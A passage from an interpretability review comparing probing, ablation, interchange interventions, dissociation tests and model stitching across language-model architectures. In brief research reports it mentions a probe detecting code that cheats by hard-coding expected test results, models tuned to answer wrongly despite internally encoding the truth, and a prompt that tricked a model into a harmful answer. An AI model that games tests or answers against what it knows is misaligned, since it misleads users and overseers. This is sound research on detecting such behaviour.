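Despite the near-zero results, Qwen and Llama might use the newline's copy of the rhyme information if the original were missing. The patch leaves "fright" in the text, where every later token can still attend to it. All three models use the rhyme word itself, since patching it changes most of their rhymes, but they differ in where the later tokens get the information. Whether Gemma is "planning" is a separate question. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) notes a stricter standard that requires an intervention to change both the future word and the words that prepare for it, but Ma and Rui counted only the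 rhymes.

"Architecture" may be the wrong word for the difference between these models, because all three are transformers. The difference does not follow model family either, since patching the newline changed at most 1% of rhymes in the Gemma-3 models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters. Gemma splits the comma and the newline into two tokens, while Qwen and Llama join them, but this cannot explain the difference on its own because the smaller Gemma models split them too. The study does not clearly show opposite use, because it has no map between the representations of its separately trained models and it compares a strong effect with almost none.

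### Chameleon and BAGEL

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* seems to offer a stronger case, because probes are informative in both Chameleon-7B and BAGEL's understanding path, but the intervention works only in Chameleon-7B. For each model, the researchers took the difference between its average text and image representations, then removed the component along this axis while the model worked on text-only problems. Some were navigation puzzles, which invite a reader to picture a scene, and others were Boolean expressions, which only require applying rules.

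In layer 5 of Chameleon-7B, the intervention lowered accuracy on navigation by 27.6 percentage points and raised it on Boolean expressions by 5.6, a gap of 33.2 points. None of 101 random directions matched the axis's effect. The researchers also tested whether the axis mattered only because it carried a lot of the activation's energy. Across layers 0 to 7, the average gap was 15.2 points for the axis and −1.9 for directions that removed an equal amount of energy.

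BAGEL has one path for understanding images and another for generating them, and both feed the same language model. A probe along the understanding axis reached 73% accuracy, but weakening that axis by half in layers 21 to 27 gave a gap of −10.9 points (−7.3 elsewhere in the paper), which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The same intervention on the generation axis gave a gap of 16.8 points (interval 10.7 to 23.0).

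A gap near zero means that the intervention affected spatial problems and controls about equally, and it may still have harmed both. BAGEL's understanding axis lies close to the direction in which the activations vary most (cosine above 0.85), so removing it disturbs much more than spatial information. Removing 16 directions from the understanding path lowered accuracy by 19.7 points on spatial problems and 32.3 points on the controls. The path therefore matters to the model, but its spatial information is hard to separate from the other information it carries.

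A poorly estimated axis can also produce a null result. In Chameleon-30B, the axis as first estimated had no selective effect in any of 19 combinations of layers and strengths. The researchers then re-estimated it using real images that had passed through the model's own image tokenizer, and removing the new axis gave a gap of 33.2 points in the middle layers. They report that re-estimating their other axes with real images barely changed them, so poor estimation is a less likely explanation for the null result in BAGEL.

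Chameleon and BAGEL are separately trained models of different designs, which meets the first condition. However, no map connects their axes, and the probes suggest that the encodings differ, since accuracy was perfect in Chameleon's layer 5 and 73% in BAGEL. The sign of BAGEL's gap is not evidence of opposite use, because the gap could well be zero. The contrast between BAGEL's two paths is better controlled, because both axes run through the same language model, but it is not a comparison between architectures.

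### Redundant and sparse encoding

*The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) compares many more models, 35 transformers from eight families. For each of seven concepts, such as sentiment and negation, Henry used 250 pairs of contrasting texts. At every layer, the difference between the average activations of the two kinds of text gives a direction for the concept. To see how much a layer matters, Henry removes the direction at that layer and measures how well the two kinds of text still separate at the end of the network. A companion paper uses the same test.

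The models fall into two groups. In Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT, a concept's direction persists through the layers after it forms, so removing it works about equally well at any of those layers. Henry calls this redundant encoding. In Qwen and Gemma, the choice of layer matters more, which he calls sparse encoding. "Sparse" here describes how a concept is spread over the network's depth and is unrelated to sparse autoencoders.

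The redundant group consists of older models and the sparse group of newer ones, so Henry cannot tell whether the encoding strategy or something else about the models' age explains the difference. He mentions that the older models represent word order with absolute positions, while the newer ones use rotary embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. However, Pythia, one of the older models, also uses rotary embeddings. Training data and methods also changed a great deal between GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5.

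The two patterns also may not be different kinds of *use*, because the measured result is the separation between activations at the last layer, which need not affect the output. In a small behavioural test, removing a concept's direction affected next-word predictions more than removing other directions did in 27 of 28 models. But removing it at the layer of greatest separation was no better than removing it at a matched control layer. Interpreting the patterns as use is especially doubtful for Gemma-2, where removing a single direction has little effect but activation patching recovers the concept almost completely. Henry concludes that single-direction ablation is the wrong tool for this model.

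Qwen doesn't always fit the sparse pattern either. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examines mistaken plus and minus signs in mathematical answers. In Llama-3.3-70B, removing one direction at layer 79 flipped 32 of 204 answers. In Qwen-2.5-72B, removing a direction from any single layer flipped at most one answer. In a broader test involving two layers, 11 of 39 answers flipped in one set of problems and 13 of 35 in another, so the effect in Qwen was spread over several layers. Both this finding and Henry's can be right, since these models are larger than Henry's and the task is different, but "sparse" would then describe how a particular model handles a particular task, not a whole model family.

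*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that a few groups of activation directions account for most of the causal influence in Mamba, while the influence is more evenly spread in a transformer. The cumulative effect on the output is similar in both. Like Henry's results, these findings concern where influence is concentrated and do not involve matched representations or opposite signs.

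### Is architecture the cause?

One apparent effect of architecture in Henry's work disappeared when he tested more models. In standard multi-head attention, each head has its own keys and values, while in grouped-query attention several heads share them. Henry compared taking a concept's direction from the layer where the texts separate most with taking it from a later layer, just past the region where the concept forms. In the first version of his paper, which used 23 models for this test, the later layer was better in 85% of the multi-head models and 29% of the grouped-query models. With 29 models, the shares were 76% and 67%, and he withdrew the claim.

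*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Removing a single attention head changed at most 43% to 63% of answers in multi-head models and at most 20% in grouped-query models. The paper tested six models on 30 problems. Grouped-query attention is the newer design, so the age of the models could again explain the difference.

*Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2025) compared two models of similar size trained on the same dataset, SlimPajama. One was a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, and the other was BTLM-3B, a transformer. The researchers fine-tuned both for chat, then used the same labelled examples of behaviours such as sycophancy and refusal to find steering directions in each. Steering worked in both models but was somewhat weaker in Mamba, where it changed the probability of a behaviour by at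 most 0.15, compared with 0.2 in BTLM.

This study is probably the closest published work to a test of the strict case, and it found no reversal. However, for each strength, Paulo and colleagues reported the layer with the largest effect in the intended direction, so their result would not show a reversal at other layers. They also did not check whether the directions in the two models encoded the same thing.

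The multimodal study tried to separate the effects of training from those of architecture by moving its axes into text-only models. Chameleon's axis lowered navigation accuracy by only 2.0 points in LLaMA-7B, and the researchers concluded that multimodal training had introduced the effect. But the two models' activation spaces are not aligned, so one would expect a result near zero even if multimodal training had not introduced the effect. The Qwen result is more informative because Qwen2.5-VL was built on Qwen2.5. The axis from Qwen2.5-VL gave a gap of 18.5 points in the text-only Qwen2.5-7B, which suggests that part of the effect existed before any training on images.

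Fine-tuning could also explain such differences, as Tam's comparison of two versions of Llama suggests. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned both Mamba and BTLM, a transformer, to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned "Alice" and wrongly when it mentioned "Bob". They trained probes only on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. A logistic-regression probe distinguished the right answers with an average AUROC of 0.76 in Mamba and 0.69 in BTLM. The same kind of tuning therefore made both models give answers that differed from the information a probe could read. If two released models differ in how their answers relate to that information, their tuning may be a simpler explanation than their architecture. Paulo and colleagues did not intervene on the representations the probes found, so the result does not show whether the models answer wrongly for Bob by reversing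 their representation of the truth.

Scale matters within a single architecture, as the smaller Gemma models show. It is not enough by itself, because Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice the size of Gemma-3-27B and shows no effect at the newline. In Mamba-2, silencing the dual heads of the 130-million-parameter model cost 2.89 nats *less* than silencing random heads on Wikipedia text, but in the 2.7-billion model it cost 1.14 nats more. Comparing a small Mamba-2 with a large one would thus reverse the sign of the result without any change of architecture. (As before, the sign is relative to random heads and does not show which way the dual heads push an output.)

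The choice of task or concept can change which model seems to use a representation more strongly. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) measured steering effects at an equal level of side effects. Steering along truthfulness directions moved the answer about twice as far in Qwen and Gemma as in LLaMA, but steering along sentiment directions moved it farthest in LLaMA.

The last alternative explanation is the random seed. Two training runs of the same design can produce different mechanisms, and for large language models there is usually only one run to study. Gemma-3-27B is a single trained network, so its five heads might be typical of the design or particular to that run. Testing more prompts or completions would not settle this. The 30 seeds that Jiang and Zhang report are random choices of heads within a model, not separate training runs.

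*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) trained small transformers to match opening and closing brackets. Probes could recover the nesting depth from their activations, but removing that information did not reduce accuracy. Accuracy collapsed when attention to the most recent unclosed bracket was blocked, and this attention mechanism was stable across random seeds. It is unknown whether the way a 27-billion-parameter model handles rhymes is also stable across seeds.

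### Training matched networks from scratch

To isolate the effect of architecture, a researcher has to train the networks instead of choosing among released ones. All of them should have the same tokenizer, objective, number of parameters and any fine-tuning, and should get the same data in the same order. It is fairer to tune the learning rate separately for each design, because different designs train best at different rates. The researcher then trains each design from several seeds and applies the same interventions to all the networks.

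In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) followed much of this plan with small networks. They trained seven architectures on associative recall, in which a network reads key-value pairs and must then give the value for one key. After "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1", for example, the query "C" should produce "3". The researchers trained every network on the same 100,032 examples and tried several widths and a range of learning rates for each architecture.

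They then corrupted the relevant key, which made the right answer unlikely, and restored the original activation at one position between the first and second layers. The table shows the percentage probability of the right answer for the widest networks of the four best-performing designs. Based combines short convolutions with a simplified form of attention, and DeltaNet is a recurrent design.

| Architecture | Intact | Key corrupted | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
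|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

In the transformer, the first layer adds information about the key "C" to the token "3", and the second layer uses that information to find "3" when "C" appears again. This two-step method is called induction. In Mamba, the first layer has already moved the answer to the query, so restoring the value token has no effect. The two networks have similar accuracy but hold the decisive information in different places, and this time the training data cannot explain the difference.

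Even here, the cause is more specific than the Mamba architecture as a whole. In the Mamba network of width 32, restoring the *key* brought the probability back to 70.9%, close to the intact network's 74.4%, so the second layer did the retrieval. Arora and colleagues also changed one component at a time. Before its state-space computation, Mamba applies a short convolution that combines each token with the few tokens before it. Mamba could not learn the task when they removed this convolution or reduced it to a single token, but it could when the convolution covered two tokens.

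On a harder version of the task, where a key and its value need not be adjacent, Mamba could learn without the convolution, using a two-layer induction method like the transformer's. The mechanism therefore depended jointly on the convolution and the task. Researchers can detect this dependence by changing one component within an architecture, but not by comparing two finished architectures.

Arora and colleagues were testing where information is stored, so they did not fit a map between the networks' representations or compare the signs of their effects. To test the strict case, a researcher would fit the map on one set of inputs and check it on another, then change the encoded property by the same amount in every network and record which way the same output moves.

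A difference in sign between architectures is stronger evidence that architecture matters when there are more seeds. Suppose five transformers all have a positive effect and five Mamba networks all have a negative one. If architecture made no difference, five positive and five negative results would split perfectly by architecture in only 2 of 252 possible arrangements, or about 0.8% of the time. With three networks of each kind and three results of each sign, a perfect split would occur by chance 10% of the time. With one network of each kind, opposite signs would always split this way.

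## Tests that separate what is encoded from what is used

To compare two architectures, a researcher first has to establish what each network encodes and what it uses. Several tests can help, and they support claims of different strength. Networks A and B make good test cases because their formulas determine the right answers. Both compute h₁ = s + t and h₂ = s − t, where s and t are independent properties of the input, but A outputs 0.5s + t and B outputs −0.5s + t. Network C has the same hidden units and outputs only t.

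### Decodability above a control

A probe for *s* scores perfectly on all three networks, and all three encode *s*. In a real network, though, a high score may reflect what the probe has learned more than what the network encodes. If the activations show which word the network is processing, a probe with enough adjustable weights can memorise that "bank" is a noun, even if the network encodes nothing about grammar.

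Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks in 2019 to detect when a probe memorises words. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) describes the procedure. The researcher gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "bank" might always belong to category 7. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. High selectivity supports the claim that the network encodes the property. If selectivity is low, the researcher should try a simpler probe.

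Accuracy can understate the difference between the two tasks. In 2020, Voita and Titov reported a layer where a probe reached 97.5% accuracy on the real task and 91.9% on the control. They also calculated how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already had the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. The real labels took 85 kilobits and the control's random labels took 470, so the activations helped far more with the real task.

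A decoding score also doesn't measure how much a property contributes to the representation. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) identified the speaker from a speech model's activations with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. These accuracies are not on a common scale, so they don't show that the speaker contributes more. Shen and colleagues therefore reversed the probe. Their encoding probe is a regression that predicts the activations from a list of known properties. To measure what one property contributes beyond the others, they refit the regression without it and calculated how much the unexplained variance in the activations rose.

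An encoding probe helps when two properties are correlated. Many words belong to a single grammatical category, so a decoder may recover the category just by recognising the word. If the encoding probe does no worse without the category, word identity already accounts for everything the category could explain. In the text and speech models that Shen and colleagues tested, syntactic and lexical properties each contributed separately.

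If *s* and *t* vary equally, an encoding probe would attribute half of the hidden units' variance to *s* and half to *t* in each of networks A, B and C. The results are the same because the probe does not use the networks' outputs. Shen and colleagues likewise note that their probe is observational and cannot show what part a property plays in the model's computation.

### Removing a property

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues used a method called amnesic probing to remove the information that probes had found. The researcher trains a linear probe for a property and subtracts the activations' component along the probe's weights. A second probe may still find the property along another direction, so the researcher repeats both steps until a new probe does no better than guessing. The rest of the network then runs on the edited activations, and the researcher measures how its behaviour changes.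 Removing directions can harm the network's performance regardless of what they encode, so a control run removes the same number of random directions.

In networks A, B and C, the probe for *s* gives both hidden units the same weight. Removing the probe's direction leaves the hidden state (t, −t). Network A then outputs 0.75t + 0.25t = t, and B outputs 0.25t + 0.75t = t. Network C already output t, so its output does not change. The test correctly shows that A and B use *s* and that C does not.

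As with the fan and the heater, measuring lost performance doesn't distinguish A from B. A's output changes by −0.5s and B's by +0.5s, so a researcher has to compare each change with the value of *s* to see the difference in sign. Averaging the changes doesn't help, because they cancel when *s* is positive as often as it is negative.

### Replacing one value with another

An interchange intervention replaces a property's value on one input with its value on another, then checks whether the output changes as predicted. Suppose network A or B is processing an input with s = 2 and t = 1, so its hidden state is (3, 1). On a second input, s = 4 and t = 0, and the state is (4, 4). The researcher copies only the part that holds s from the second run into the first. The new state should be (5, 3), which encodes s = 4 and t = 1. A's output rises from 2 to 3 and B's falls from 0 to −1, as their formulas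 predict. This match supports a claim about how each network uses s, including whether s raises or lowers the output.

The difficult step is finding the part that holds *s*, because neither unit holds it alone, and copying a single unit can give the wrong sign. Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search in 2023 for variables spread over many units. Like the tests Sutter and colleagues examined, it starts from a variable in an algorithm the network might follow. It looks for a rotation of the activation space in which a few coordinates hold that variable. For each pair of inputs, it rotates both states, copies the chosen coordinates from one to the other, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. It then compares the output with the algorithm's prediction and adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, to reduce the error. In both A and B, a successful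 search for *s* would find a coordinate proportional to h₁ + h₂.

Because the search rotates the state back after each copy, the rotation alone cannot reverse the sign of an effect, but the search can settle on a mixture of properties. Suppose *s* and *t* always rise and fall together in the training pairs. When both rise by 1, h₁ rises by 2, so copying h₁ raises B's output by 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, the same effect that *s* has in network A. A search that started from A's algorithm could find that algorithm in B with perfect accuracy, and would fail only on new pairs where *s* changes and *t* doesn't. Replacing the rotation with a flexible non-linear map creates a worse problem, as Sutter and colleagues showed with networks with random weights.

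### Predicting the sign on new inputs

The remedy is to predict the direction of an effect before testing for it. Truong credits this requirement to Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), who wanted an intervention to change one intended factor, leave the rest as intact as possible, and move behaviour in the direction that linguistic theory predicts. For example, an edit that makes a singular subject plural should make "are" more likely and "is" less likely.

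To test how a network uses *s*, a researcher would find the direction of *s* on one set of inputs, then record a prediction of which output should move, which way and by roughly how much. The test should use new inputs in which other properties vary independently of *s*. Raising *s* by 1 should move A's output by +0.5 and B's by −0.5, and lowering *s* by 1 should reverse both. The reversal helps distinguish use from damage, since an edit that only damaged the network would tend to hurt performance in both directions. Edits along random directions of the same length show how much the output moves by chance. The researcher should also report how many inputs produced the predicted change, since a few large effects can determine an average.

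A successful edit to a single run supports a claim about that run only. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a prompt that tricked a model into a harmful answer. If changing the model's activations produces a refusal, the edit would have prevented the harmful answer in that run. Extending the result to other prompts requires further evidence about how the model works, so the prediction has to succeed on inputs that weren't used to choose the edit.

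### Single and double dissociation

In a single dissociation, an intervention changes one measure and leaves another unchanged. Suppose removing some features lowers a probe's score but doesn't change the model's next token. The model may not need those features to choose the token. But the token may also be harder to change than the probe's score, since it stays the same until another token scores higher.

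A double dissociation adds a second intervention with the reverse effect, changing the token but not the probe's score. A difference in sensitivity cannot explain both results. The logic comes from research on brain damage, where one injury may impair speech but not comprehension, while another does the opposite.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, looked for a double dissociation in two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In each run, they traced both the model's score for its next token and a probe's score for a concept such as toxicity back to the features that produced them. The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce the output of the part of each layer that processes tokens separately.

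They then took 50 prompts per concept and removed the features that appeared only in the probe's trace, only in the token's trace, or in both. The table gives the results for two concepts in Gemma.

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next tokens changed | Truthfulness score | Next tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's trace | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
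| Only in the token's trace | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

The toxicity results show a clear double dissociation, and the pattern in Llama was similar. The dissociation is weaker for truthfulness, because removing the probe's own features changed a quarter of the tokens and the shared features accounted for most of the probe's score. The Llama results are not a useful test for truthfulness, because the probe was only 55.2% accurate.

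The 100% figure is partly to be expected, because Palit and colleagues selected the token features for having made that particular token likely. They also removed more features than for the toxicity probe, about 347 compared with 190. They report no results for random sets of the same size, so it is unclear how many tokens would have changed if any 347 active features had been removed.

An edit could also lower the probe's score without making the probe worse at distinguishing toxic text from harmless text, if the score fell equally for both. The sentiment results suggest that this could matter, because the most informative feature appeared in 87 of 100 prompts and fired about equally on positive and negative film reviews. Removing a feature like that could change the average score without removing much information about sentiment.

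Finally, Palit and colleagues counted only changes to the most likely next token. A model that recognises an insult in a report may not use that information to finish the current phrase, but may use it a sentence later. The experiment therefore separates the features that a probe's score depends on from those that one token depends on. This is a weaker result than their conclusion that "knowing and saying" rely on separate circuits.

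### Features shared by a probe and an output

*Decodability is Not Causality* used random feature sets of matching size and an output directly related to the concept. The researchers instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer factual statements incorrectly, and used a probe that could tell the true statements from the false ones. They ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each feature. The two top-200 lists shared 22 features, compared with about 2.4 expected by chance.

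They then removed 16 features that ranked highly on both lists, 16 that ranked highly only for the probe, and 16 random ones. Removing the shared features changed 13.0% of the model's answers, compared with 6.1% for the probe-only features and 1.0% for the random ones. The probe's score shifted more when the probe-only features were removed (a relative shift of 0.24) than when the shared ones were (0.05). Every output remained a valid "True" or "False".

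The probe-only features also affect the model's answers, since removing them changed about six times as many answers as removing random features. The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller, at 12.2% versus 8.5%, when the researchers chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half. The two sets differ in degree, which falls short of a strict double dissociation.

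A comparison of other ways to choose 16 features makes the contrast weaker still. The table gives averages over five repetitions.

| How the researchers chose 16 features | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe's score, including how strongly each feature fires | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Direction closest to the probe's | 6.1% | 0.164 |
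| Sensitivity of the output alone | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| At random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The set of features in the first row was chosen without any information about the model's answers, yet it changed more of them than any other set. Removing the probe's entire direction changed only slightly more, 18.1%. The probe had therefore picked out information that the model uses, and comparing directions alone was a poor way to find the features that carry it. The researchers similarly conclude that the failure is specific to a ranking that ignores how active the features are.

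The experiment also gives some evidence about sign. In a test on 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". But the model had answered "True" 710 times and "False" only 90 times, so many more answers could change from "True" to "False". The change affected 12.1% of the "True" answers and 4.4% of the "False" ones. The effect still favours "False", but the imbalance is much smaller than in the raw counts.

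Removing 96 shared features changed 31% of answers, but removing all 126 changed only 10%, because the lowest-ranked features pushed the answer the opposite way. Testing only the full set would have led to an underestimate of how much the model relied on the higher-ranked ones.

A side test on another model shows that an edit can also miss the information a probe uses. The probe used Qwen3-8B's activations to detect code that cheats by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoder's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the probe's margin between cheating and non-cheating code. Removing 50 selected features changed 32.7% of the probe's classifications on the reconstructed activations but only 2.1% on the original ones. The researchers do not draw causal conclusions from this test. In the main experiment, by contrast, the edits did shift the probe's output. Checking that the reconstruction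 preserves the probe's signal should therefore come before editing any features.

### Moving probes and steering vectors between models

Testing whether two models use a representation in opposite ways requires making the same edit in both. A probe direction and a steering direction can differ even within one model. Suppose a network's first unit holds the temperature plus a sensor error, and its second unit holds only the error. The best probe for temperature subtracts the second unit from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). But when the room warms by one degree, only the first unit changes, so the right steering vector is (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) would also change the network's estimate of the error.

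*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* found that the directions that best detect truthfulness steer a model less than the mean difference, which is the difference between its average activations on true and false answers. It tested three language models, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The best probes had an AUROC of about 0.96, but steering with directions at or near the best probe moved the models' answers only 21% to 64% as far as steering with the mean difference, when side effects on unrelated text were equal. In Gemma, the mean difference still steered the model even though it was close to useless as a probe, with an AUROC of 0.596.

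A researcher who moves steering vectors and probe weights to another model also has to convert them differently. Suppose the hidden unit in a second fan's network measures temperature in tenths of a degree, so its value is always ten times that in the first. The steering vector that adds one degree is then 1 in the first network and 10 in the second, while the probe weight that converts the unit's value to degrees is 1 in the first and 0.1 in the second.

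For larger networks, let the map from model A's states to model B's be h_B ≈ Mh_A + b. If a steering vector δ changes A's state to h_A + δ, the mapped state changes by

M(h_A + δ) + b − (Mh_A + b) = Mδ,

so the vector to add in B is Mδ. A probe with weights w computes the score wᵀh_A, which is not available when only B is running. The researcher therefore needs a map in the other direction, h_A ≈ Nh_B + c, which gives

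wᵀh_A ≈ wᵀNh_B + wᵀc = (Nᵀw)ᵀh_B + a constant.

The probe's weights in B are therefore Nᵀw. If N is the exact inverse of M, they follow the same rule as a network's own readout weights under a change of basis. If M is also a rotation, Nᵀw equals Mw, so the weights transform the same way as activations.

The researchers fitted M and N on 12,800 texts without labels for truthfulness or sentiment. They then moved each model's probes and steering vectors to the other two models, which gave 12 comparisons. A transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. A transferred steering vector had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own vector, and did worse than the corresponding probe in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

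There is only limited evidence that the models agree more on how to encode a concept than on how to use it. AUROC is compressed near its maximum, so a transferred probe can lose a lot of separation and still score well. On a scale that corrects for this, the probes kept 65% to 79% of their separation, and their advantage over steering held in only 9 of 12 comparisons. By the criteria set in advance, 9 of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive. The maps also fitted the concept texts worse than neutral text, so part of the loss in steering may come from the maps. The 12 comparisons are not independent, because they involve only three models.

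A test in which the researchers deliberately applied the wrong rule is more useful for detecting opposite use. Under the steering rule, Gemma's steering vectors for truthfulness had 62% of the normal effect in LLaMA and 69% in Qwen. Under the probe rule, which is the wrong one for steering vectors, they had −13% and −3%. Someone who had used the probe rule by mistake could have taken the −13% for a weak reversal.

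Even after a map has aligned two models, the angle between two directions can be misleading about whether they have similar effects. Two sentiment vectors mapped into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own sentiment vector, yet each produced at least 70% of that vector's effect, with the same sign. The researchers think that most of Gemma's own vector lies along directions that don't carry sentiment.

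Decodable information may also not correspond between networks. Truong trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 97 and measured 15 properties of their weights, activations and optimisation. Within a training run, these properties helped predict how the network would respond to a brief increase in weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Truong then used them to find networks in other runs that would respond in the same way. Using the properties seemed to improve the matches by 16.1% over using weight size and loss alone, but 30% of placebo versions with partly shuffled properties did at least as well. The study covered one task and one architecture, but it shows why a successful probe in each of two networks does not establish that the two match.

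### Stitching networks together

Model stitching tests the match more directly by connecting the first half of one network to the second half of another. The researcher cuts both networks at a chosen layer, runs them on the same inputs and fits a map from A's activations at the cut to B's. A's first half then feeds B's second half through this map, with all the original weights frozen. The researcher also builds the reverse combination, with its own map, and measures how *s* affects the output of the two original and two stitched networks.

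For networks A and B, the map is the identity because their hidden states are equal on every input. Connecting A's upstream half to B's downstream half gives −0.5s + t, and the reverse combination gives 0.5s + t. The downstream half determines the sign of the s term, as it should if only the readouts differ.

Network D illustrates a difference in encoding. Its hidden units are −s + t and −s − t, and it has A's output weights, so its output is 0.75(−s + t) − 0.25(−s − t) = −0.5s + t, the same as B's. Suppose a researcher made A and D by fine-tuning copies of one network and knows that their units still correspond. Then no map is needed between the halves, and the effects of increasing *s* by 1 are as follows.

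| Upstream half | Downstream half | A and B: different readouts | A and D: different encodings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| A | The other network | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| The other network | A | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| The other network | The other network | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The original networks in the first and last rows behave the same in both cases, so only the stitched networks show where the difference is. With D, the *upstream* half determines the sign.

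Separately trained networks have no corresponding units, so the researcher has to fit a map between them. For A and D, a map fitted on matched inputs would swap D's two units and reverse their signs, turning (−s + t, −s − t) into A's (s + t, s − t). The difference between the networks then appears in the readout instead, so the contrast in the last two columns can be drawn only when something other than the fitted map sets the correspondence between units.

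If the map is perfect and the cut is complete, B's downstream half receives the same activations that B's own upstream half would have produced, so the stitched network must reproduce B's output. The test therefore measures how well an imperfect map reproduces that output on new inputs. If A does not encode *s*, or the map loses it, *s* will have little effect on the stitched output. If *s* has a clear effect in both stitched networks, and each effect has the same sign as in the network that supplied the downstream half, this is good evidence that the encodings match well enough for each network to use the other's and that the readouts oppose each other.

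This only works if the researcher fits the map on activations alone. Suppose they instead trained it to make the stitched network give the right answer, defined as A's output, 0.5s + t. The map from A to B could then swap the two units and reverse their signs. With s = 2 and t = 1, it would turn A's state (3, 1) into (−1, −3), and B's readout would give 0.25 × (−1) − 0.75 × (−3) = 2. This matches A's output, although B itself outputs 0. Because the map compensates for the difference in sign, the researcher would wrongly conclude that the two readouts agree.

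Restricting the map to rotations and reflections would not prevent this, since swapping and negating two units is a reflection. Comparing the mapped state, (−1, −3), with B's real state on this input, (3, 1), would reveal the problem. The texts used to fit the map should include inputs on which *s* varies, so that the map can preserve it, but the fit should not use the labels or either network's output.

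In language models, the researcher can cut at the residual stream across all tokens. A cut between two layers is also complete in Mamba, because each later layer builds its own recurrent state from the stream it receives. The simplest comparison uses models with the same tokenizer, so their token positions line up. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues that used similar maps to transfer features between models of different sizes in one family. In 2026, Gorbett and Jana connected one model's final states to another's output head. Neither study seems to have tested for readouts with opposite signs.

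### The least evidence for each claim

The table lists the weakest evidence that can support each claim about encoding and use. It is modeled loosely on the causal ladder that Joshi and colleagues use. Each claim also requires the evidence in the rows above it.

| Claim | Least evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| The network encodes the property | On new inputs, a probe recovers the property clearly better than it learns a control task |
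| The network uses the property | Changing or removing the property inside the network changes a stated output more than random edits of the same size |
| Two networks use the property with opposite signs | Their encodings match under a map fitted on activations alone, and the same change in the property raises an output in one network and lowers the same output in the other, on new inputs and with the reverse result when the change is reversed |
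| The signs differ because of architecture | Networks that share their data and training but differ in architecture show the opposite signs, and the sign is consistent across several seeds of each design |

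## How tests produce false dissociations

Researchers usually report a dissociation when a probe recovers a property from a network's activations but an intervention on that property does not change the output. If the intervention misses its target, the unchanged output will look like evidence that the network does not use the property it encodes. If the intervention misses in one network but not in another, the two will seem to use the same information differently.

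### Reading along one direction and moving along another

The earlier network with a sensor error has hidden units T + e and e, where T is the room's temperature and e is the error. Its best temperature probe has weights (1, −1), but one degree of warming changes the hidden state by (1, 0). Neuroscientists call the weights a filter and the change a pattern. Haufe and colleagues studied this difference in brain recordings in 2014. They showed that a decoder can give a heavy weight to a channel that carries no signal, as Emneby, Yocum and Allen note in *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026). Likewise, the network's second unit contains no information about the temperature, but the probe needs it to cancel the error.

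Suppose this network's output is the sum of its two units, T + 2e, which rises by one with every degree. Steering the network by adding the probe's weights, (1, −1), doesn't change the output, because the two additions cancel in the sum. Ablation doesn't change it either. Subtracting the state's component along (1, −1) leaves (T/2 + e, T/2 + e), and the sum is still T + 2e. Researchers would normally take a perfect probe and two null interventions as a clear dissociation, yet the output depends on the temperature in every room.

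Converting the filter into a pattern before intervening fixes this. For a single linear probe, the pattern is the covariance matrix of the activations times the probe's weights, divided by the variance of the probe's output. If T and e are independent and have variances σ² and τ², the first entry of the product is (σ² + τ²) − τ² = σ², and the second is τ² − τ² = 0. Dividing by σ², the variance of the probe's output T, gives the pattern (1, 0). Adding this pattern raises the network's output by one, as it should. But like an alignment map, a pattern can mix up properties that vary together in the sample, such as heat and damp.

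### Directions that barely vary

Fitting a probe can also produce a useless direction by accident. Emneby and colleagues break the activations into uncorrelated directions and work out how much weight a regression probe gives each one:

w = c / (v + λ/n).

Here *c* is the direction's covariance with the property, *v* is the direction's variance, *n* is the number of examples, and λ is a penalty on large weights. λ is zero in ordinary least squares and positive in ridge regression.

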